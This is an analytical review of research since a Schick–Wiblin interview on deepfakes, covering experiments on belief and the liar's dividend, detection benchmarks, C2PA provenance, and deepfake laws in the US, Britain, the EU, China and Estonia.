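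Later results are more mixed. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false claims about either the missing airliner MH370 or Russia's invasion of Ukraine, presented as text, AI-made still images or real video in a false context. Video was more credible and engaging than text for Ukraine, but not for the airliner, and the AI images rarely outperformed text or video. The experiment included no deepfake video, so its results apply more to cheapfakes, which Schick considered the greater political danger in 2021.

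Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 participants and found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. This is the best evidence for Schick's view of video, but it is hard to reconcile with the Warren experiment. Dan used several kinds of scandal, so a peculiarity of one script is less likely to explain the result. Across the experiments, video was modestly better at making people believe that something happened, but not consistently better at changing what they think.

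### Damage without belief

Wiblin and Schick mostly discussed whether people would believe fakes. But a fake can hurt its target even when viewers don't believe it. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) tested a deepfake and a cheapfake of the same politician in an experiment with 802 people. Viewers found neither very credible, but both left them with a false impression. The deepfake also lowered their opinion of the politician.

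PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fact-checks made deepfakes less believable but did not restore the reputations of the politicians shown in them. Michael Hameleers and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week in 2021. Some of the Americans watched a doctored video in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol.

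Dan found the opposite in her experiment, where a journalistic fact-check reduced the harm. The content of the fakes may explain some of the difference. Someone who learns that a bribe never took place no longer has that reason to think worse of the accused. But the Pelosi video linked a famous politician with an event that already aroused strong feelings, and a correction repeats the link. Neither experiment tested this explanation. Hameleers and van der Meer found that fact-checks reduced credibility about equally for text, images and video, so forged pictures do not seem unusually resistant to correction, though the viewer's feeling about the person may be.

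### Denying a scandal

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experimental test of the liar's dividend. The researchers ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented statement that dismissed the story as false or the video as a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

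Both versions of the denial worked against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a denial. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, the figures were 58% and about 49%. Denials of video had no clear benefit in three of four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, the statement blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

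That exception could be an early sign of change. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments. But the second experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when attacks on the other party may have been unusually appealing, and it recruited participants from a different survey platform. The wording may also explain part of the difference between text and video. Calling a video a deepfake is a bolder claim than calling a written story untrue, because it implies that somebody fabricated the video.

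Schick expected denials to work best for people with loyal followers. Blaming opponents did raise support most within the politician's own party, by 0.28 standard deviations, but it also raised it by 0.17 among the other party's voters. Those voters mostly moved from strong to milder opposition, which would rarely change a vote.

These results show that lying helps, but they don't show that it helps because the public is aware of fakes, as the phrase "liar's dividend" implies. The third experiment tested this most directly, by comparing a claim of misinformation with a plain denial and with an apology. Among 2,996 people who read about a scandal, the claim of misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that liars may have gained about as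 much in the past, although they add that plain denials may also work better in an age of misinformation. Their evidence that denial works is therefore much stronger than their evidence that deepfakes have made it more effective.

In the second experiment, a denial raised support by about 0.08 standard deviations, but the gain disappeared when a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim followed. The exchange took a few minutes. Outside a survey, a politician can repeat a denial for months, allies can spread it, and many people who hear it will never see the correction. Repetition could also make the excuse less convincing, but none of the five experiments tested repetition.

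### Denying a video instead of apologising

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it premature to conclude that false denials fail against video. They noted that half the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, who might already have accepted them as real. In early 2024 they therefore showed American footage to a German sample of 182 people, most of them students.

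The clips showed two state legislators, Dade Phelan of Texas and Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their words during speeches. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised, and rated the politician's leadership from 1 to 7. Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01 respectively.

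This is a very large effect, roughly one standard deviation. It need not contradict the American results, because the American video experiments compared denial with silence, while the German experiment compared it with an apology. Neither included the other's comparison condition. Slurred speech has innocent explanations, and an apology rules out most of them. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the harm done by confessing rather than the benefit of lying.

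The American text experiments complicate this explanation. In those experiments, claiming uncertainty did about 0.17 standard deviations better than silence and 0.10 better than an apology, so apologising seems to have been no worse than saying nothing. But those politicians were apologising for offensive remarks, and an apology can repair some of the offence. An apology for being drunk at work confirms a failing in the quality the German participants were rating. Adding a silent condition to the German experiment would show how much this difference matters.

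Grohmann and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect came from people believing the video was fake:

1. Reading the deepfake claim instead of the apology raised participants' rating of how likely the video was to be manipulated by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale.
2. Each extra point on that scale went with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher.
3. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.20 points.
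4. The total effect was 1.22 points, so about a sixth of it ran through belief that the video was fake.

The 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.075 to 0.368 points, or about 6% to 30% of the total. Even this range is uncertain, because the researchers assigned the statements at random but not the beliefs. Someone who already liked the politician might have been readier to call the video fake. On the best estimate, though, most of the benefit did not depend on persuading anyone that the video was fake. A denial can apparently help a politician in other ways, perhaps by making them look firm or by avoiding a confession.

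Participants were suspicious even of real footage. People who had read Phelan's apology, in which he accepted that the video was genuine, still gave it an average of 4.09 on the manipulation scale, where 4 meant "undecided". This looks like the general doubt Schick predicted, but the researchers may have created some of it by defining deepfakes immediately before asking participants whether the video was one.

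Schick also feared that false denials would erode trust in the media generally. The American experiments found no such effect when they compared denial with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but also 0.09 lower after a plain denial. Apologies may simply raise trust, since a politician who apologises confirms that the journalists were right. The German experiment found no difference in media trust even when the comparison was with an apology, but it was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. One denial evidently does little to people's general trust in the media, but these experiments can't show whether years of denials do more.

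### Warning people about deepfakes

Near the end of the interview, Wiblin proposed public stunts in which fake videos would show celebrities saying outrageous things and then reveal the trick, for example by showing the celebrity breaking into pieces. Schick agreed that "inoculation is key", despite the catch-22 she described.

A lesson can make viewers doubt real footage if it makes them more suspicious without making them better at telling real clips from fake ones. Suppose H is now the share of fake clips a viewer calls fake, and F is the share of real clips the viewer wrongly calls fake. The viewer's ability to tell them apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F). Good teaching raises H and lowers F or leaves it unchanged, so d′ goes up. A warning that only makes people more suspicious raises both H and F, so viewers catch more fakes but are no better at telling them from real clips.

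John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found the second pattern in two American survey experiments published in 2022. General warnings about deepfakes made participants more inclined to think that the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones, and did not make them better at spotting manipulated videos. Grohmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Toni van der Meer and two colleagues similarly found that warnings about misinformation could make accurate news seem less credible. These findings support Schick's worry on this point.

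The harm from such suspicion depends on how common fakes are. If ten of 1,000 clips are deepfakes and a warning leads people to reject an extra 10% of everything they see, they catch one more deepfake and reject 99 more real clips. If half the clips were fake, the same warning would lead them to reject 50 more fakes and 50 more real clips. Schick told Wiblin that deepfakes were a "tiny tiny tiny fraction" of online media, and under those conditions a general warning was a poor trade-off. The trade-off improves as fakes become more common, although viewers would still gain more from learning to tell fakes from real clips.

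Some kinds of teaching seem to help people spot deepfakes. One of the researchers behind a newer study wrote in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both made people better at identifying deepfakes of politicians. In the Warren experiments, Barari and colleagues found that broad political and digital literacy protected people better than short informational prompts. Such literacy takes years to acquire, and people who have it may differ in other ways from people who don't, so a course might not produce the same benefit.

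Schick's own example of inoculation suited the problem better than Wiblin's stunts. The AI company Dessa had cloned the podcaster Joe Rogan's voice and built a website, Faux Rogan, where visitors guessed whether each clip was the real man or the clone. A stunt shows people only a fake, so the simplest lesson to draw from it is to trust nothing. In a quiz that mixes real and fake clips, a player who calls everything fake gets every real clip wrong. Researchers testing such a game need to count both the fakes that players miss and the real clips they call fake, since players could catch more fakes just by becoming more suspicious.

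Fact-checks avoid some of the difficulty because they address one recording, not recordings in general. They arrive late and may leave a reputation damaged, but they give people no reason to doubt the next video. People also have less to learn now from general announcements that deepfakes exist. By November 2022, only 8% of the Americans in the denial experiments had not heard of them, and image and video generators have since become widely used. Most of the experiments on warnings and denials tested people who were much less used to synthetic media than viewers are now, so today's viewers may be better at judging a suspicious clip, or quicker to dismiss a real one.

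## Tests of the countermeasures: detection, provenance and law

Schick expected little from software that detects fakes and much more from cameras that sign authentic recordings. She wanted consent and labelling to guide the law, but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

### Facebook's detection contest

Schick told Wiblin that detectors said to be 90% or 95% accurate were that accurate only on material like their training data. Her example was Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, whose winner, she recalled, had claimed "90% efficacy". She said better detectors would also prompt better forgeries, so detection could only be a "risk mitigation strategy".

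The published scores were lower. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the training material, face swaps of people who had agreed to take part. VentureBeat reported that the best score on the public data was 82.56%. Facebook then ran the models on videos it had kept from the entrants. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) gives the top score on those videos as 65.18% and reports that the winner had ranked fourth on the public data and the runner-up 37th.

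The 65.18% that Facebook called "accuracy" is probably the winning model's average confidence in the right answer (a geometric mean), not the share of videos it classified correctly, which may have been higher. The contest ranked models by log loss, L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ, where N is the number of videos and pᵢ is the probability a model gave to the correct answer for video i. The winner's log loss was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518, which matches the published percentage. If the 82.56% came from the same formula, Schick's 90% could be about right for familiar videos. The change in rankings supports her main point either way, because the models that did best on familiar videos were not the best on new ones.

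### Fakes collected online

Researchers have since tested detectors on fakes that people had posted online. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered video, audio and images from 88 websites in 52 languages. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real item (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. Commercial products did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, as *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes.

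Poor tuning explains part of the gap. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) used better training settings to raise the accuracy of an open-source method to 81%, after it had scored between 60% and 70%. The best commercial product had scored 82%.

Chandra and colleagues also found that human forensic analysts were still more accurate than commercial detectors on fakes from 2024. Schick had expected human analysis to become redundant "pretty quickly", because fakes would become too good and too numerous. Analysts may well be too slow to check so many fakes.

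Detectors do worse outside the laboratory for several reasons. A detector learns whatever separates the fakes in its training set from the real items, which may have nothing to do with forgery. If the real photographs are JPEG files and the fakes are not, the detector can score well by recognising JPEG compression. *VendorBench-100* (2026) lists such shortcuts among the known flaws of laboratory tests. Different generators also leave different traces, so a detector that has learned to spot face swaps may miss the output of a diffusion model. Social media platforms shrink and recompress uploads, which can erase the fine detail that contains the traces. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tested detectors on more than 500,000 deepfake images. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60%, and basic changes to the images, such as JPEG compression,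 could make detectors perform much worse.

Detectors also become outdated. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested academic and government detectors on political deepfakes from social media and judged neither group good enough. The government detectors did worse, perhaps partly because the American military research programme behind them had ended and nobody was updating them.

### When most images are real

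Fakes are rare, which is an argument against general warnings and also means that most of a detector's alarms are false. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), an October test on AI-made images in circulation, gives the error rates needed to calculate the share of false alarms. The last column of the table applies those rates to a collection in which 1% of images are fake.

| Type of detector | Fakes flagged | Real photographs flagged | Share of flagged images that are real |
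|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 91% |
| Specialised forensic models | 38.7% | 17.8% | 98% |
| Visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 98% |

In a set of 10,000 images containing 100 fakes, a general-purpose model would flag about 52 of the fakes and about 550 of the 9,900 real photographs, so about 91% of the flagged images would be real. If half the images were fake, only about 10% of the flagged images would be real. In general, the share of flagged images that are real is f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + rb], where b is the share of images that are fake, r the share of fakes flagged and f the share of real photographs flagged.

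A platform that deleted everything its detector flagged would therefore delete many more real photographs than fakes. Each false alarm would also give somebody a technical-looking excuse to deny that a real photograph is genuine. A detector is more useful to a journalist who already has good reason to doubt a particular picture, because the chance that it is fake is then much higher than 1%.

The general-purpose models in the test, such as Gemini and Kimi, can draw on knowledge of events as well as the picture itself. This is closer to how a fact-checker works than to the pixel analysis Schick had in mind. Gemini did best, with an average of 79% across fakes and real photographs. The approach can also mislead, as when a GPT model classified a forged picture of a fire as real because the lighting and terrain looked right.

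### How a provenance record works

Schick preferred to authenticate real recordings. She praised the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe leads, and a new alliance called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. The coalition has since published a technical standard, which the public sees under the name Content Credentials. It works as follows:

1. **Capture.** The camera takes a picture and notes details such as the time and the device.
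2. **Hash.** Software in the camera runs the picture through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, the hash. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash.
3. **Signed record.** The camera puts the hash and the details into a record called a manifest, signs it with a secret key and attaches it to the file. A certificate ties the matching public key to the signer.
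4. **Edits.** When somebody crops the picture in compatible software, the program writes a new manifest with the edit and the new hash. It includes the old manifest as an "ingredient" and signs the result.
5. **Verification.** A viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then checks the signature with the public key and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

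If every check succeeds, the viewer knows who signed the file and that it has not changed since. The signer is usually a camera maker or software company, not the photographer. A valid signature does not prove that the scene is true. Someone can point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, and a false caption can turn a properly signed photograph into a cheapfake. Schick overstated the benefit when she told Wiblin that journalists would no longer have to argue about whether their video was real.

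Devices that sign images can also fail. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III would sign an image from another source if he loaded it through the multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

A more common problem is that platforms strip the manifest when they process an upload. A verifier then cannot tell the picture from one that never had a manifest. Most authentic recordings still have none, so a missing manifest is not evidence of forgery. The C2PA standard allows for an invisible watermark or a stored fingerprint of the picture. Software can use either to find the lost manifest in a database, but this helps only if the platform or the viewer looks for it.

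Provenance is therefore strong evidence against a false denial only if the witness recorded on a signing device and the file reached the public with its record intact. The teenager who filmed George Floyd's death posted her video on Facebook, so provenance could have supported it only if her phone had signed the file and Facebook had kept the record.

### Who uses it

Schick predicted that persuading companies to adopt provenance would be harder than building the tools. She noted that Microsoft and Twitter were involved and Facebook was not. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, joined the C2PA's steering committee in September 2024. Twitter left the effort after Elon Musk bought the company.

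Camera and phone makers have made real progress, but social platforms have done much less. Leica sold the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and since 2025 Google's Pixel 10 phones have attached them to every picture from the standard camera app. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, in a description they had to open. In an audit the same year, the news site Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled about 30%.

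Meta, which owns Instagram, joined the coalition, but that evidently did not ensure that users saw the labels. Both tests used AI-made material, but a platform that ignores the provenance record on a fake is unlikely to show one on a real photograph. Schick's prediction has held up well, since some phones now routinely sign pictures but the public rarely sees the signatures.

Companies may have little reason to change this voluntarily. Labels cost money and may make popular posts less attractive, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. As passed in October 2025, a California law requires large platforms to detect and disclose provenance data from January 2027.

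### Laws on sexual deepfakes

Schick told Wiblin that no country had a national law against deepfake pornography. South Korea already had one, in force since June 2020, which made it an offence to make sexual deepfakes for distribution or to distribute them. Schick was right that Britain and the United States had no such national law. She described actresses whose quickest remedy was a copyright claim by the company that owned the original pornographic film.

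The US Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 and immediately banned knowingly publishing real or synthetic intimate images without consent. The ban added to criminal deepfake rules in almost every state, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms that don't comply face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

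The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Ohio. He used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone to make over 700 illicit images, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). He received 15 years in prison, 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, so the sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for publishing a deepfake alone. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal rules, has begun its action against companies with warning letters to 12 firms that offer "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.

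In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime since January 2024, and creating one or asking someone to create it has been a crime since February 2026. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain also has a 48-hour removal rule. In November 2025, the regulator Ofcom fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages, a penalty that would not have protected an adult victim.

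The European Union has gone further by banning AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, deploy or use them in the EU. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, depending on the offender, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services.

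Mantzarlis (2026) reported with Benjamin Shultz in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The ten had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Many relied on a checkbox where users confirmed that they had consent. The reporters uploaded a photorealistic picture of an invented person to ten sites. None rejected it, and six produced a nude image for free. Because the person did not exist, the test could not prove that the sites broke the law, but it showed how little they check the pictures users upload.

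The one site that had disappeared was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026) complained that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban. A few days is too short a time to judge a law, but the early difficulties are the ones Schick expected. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm comes from small sites, often outside the EU, while the EU's strictest duties for platforms apply only to the largest ones.

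Wiblin argued that a law could still be worthwhile if it halved abuse, because people who use deepfakes against someone they know often live in the same country as their victim. Strahler's case fits this argument, since American police could find and arrest him. Nobody has shown how much any of these laws has reduced abuse. The number of convictions isn't a reliable measure, because it may rise when policing improves or the crime becomes more common.

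Another of Schick's forecasts about the law has fared badly. She suspected that companies wanting to license celebrities' digital likenesses would shape the rules on consent more than campaigners against pornography. Commercial interests did win some laws, such as Tennessee's 2024 protection for musicians' voices, but the American, British and European measures all began as responses to sexual abuse.

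### Labels in Europe and China

Schick thought a label could replace consent for satire, since satirists will rarely get permission from their targets. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Since 2 August 2026, it has required people and organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them, with lighter disclosure for evident satire and art. Companies that provide AI generators must also add machine-readable marks to their output. According to the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

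The disclosure rule, however, exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and they include many of those who post deepfakes. The people most determined to deceive will use software that adds no mark, or remove the mark afterwards. Labelling can make honest publishers more transparent, but an unlabelled video may still be fake.

Schick mistook China's 2020 rules on online audio and video for an outright ban on deepfakes, which could be legal if properly labelled. Article 11 required anyone who used deep learning to make or publish inauthentic recordings to label them, and Article 12 required platforms to stop transmitting unlabelled ones until they were labelled.

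China has since adopted both principles Schick favoured. Under rules in force since January 2023, companies that offer face or voice editing must tell users to get consent from anyone they imitate. Since September 2025, AI-made content has needed a hidden label in the file's metadata, and also a visible label if it could mislead the public. Platforms must check for the hidden label, which would address the failure the *Washington Post* found elsewhere.

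Schick was mistaken about the text, but her fear that Beijing would dismiss real footage as fake still holds, because a labelling rule does not prevent this. Labels can inform viewers in a country with independent courts and newspapers, but in a country with neither, the government can use the same labels to mislead them.

### Estonia's defences

Wiblin asked about Estonia as a "ray of hope", and Schick agreed that it had built resistance to Russian disinformation across society. She mentioned lessons in schools, a government strategy and volunteers known as "elves" who fight falsehoods online. She warned that the same approach might not work in the United States, where much disinformation is domestic.

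She also wrongly called Estonia "very homogenous". More than a fifth of its people are ethnic Russians, and Russian-language media can reach them directly. In April 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn. False reports about the memorial helped provoke two nights of riots, and a wave of cyberattacks followed.

Estonia has made substantial efforts since then. Secondary-school pupils take a 35-hour course on media and influence, and volunteers from the country's Defence League run Propastop, a blog that exposes propaganda. In 2015 the public broadcaster opened a Russian-language television channel.

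Nobody appears to have measured how much these efforts reduced belief in disinformation. The Open Society Institute in Sofia usually ranks Estonia near the top of its Media Literacy Index, but the index measures conditions such as press freedom, school test results and trust in other people, not whether Estonians reject false stories. A country with good schools and a free press could score well without any programme against disinformation.

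A better test would compare pupils who had taken the media course with similar pupils who had not, using both true and false reports. Measuring the effect of the television channel would be harder. Estonia took several Russian channels off the air in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so a later change in Russian speakers' beliefs could come from the new channel, the loss of the old ones or the war.
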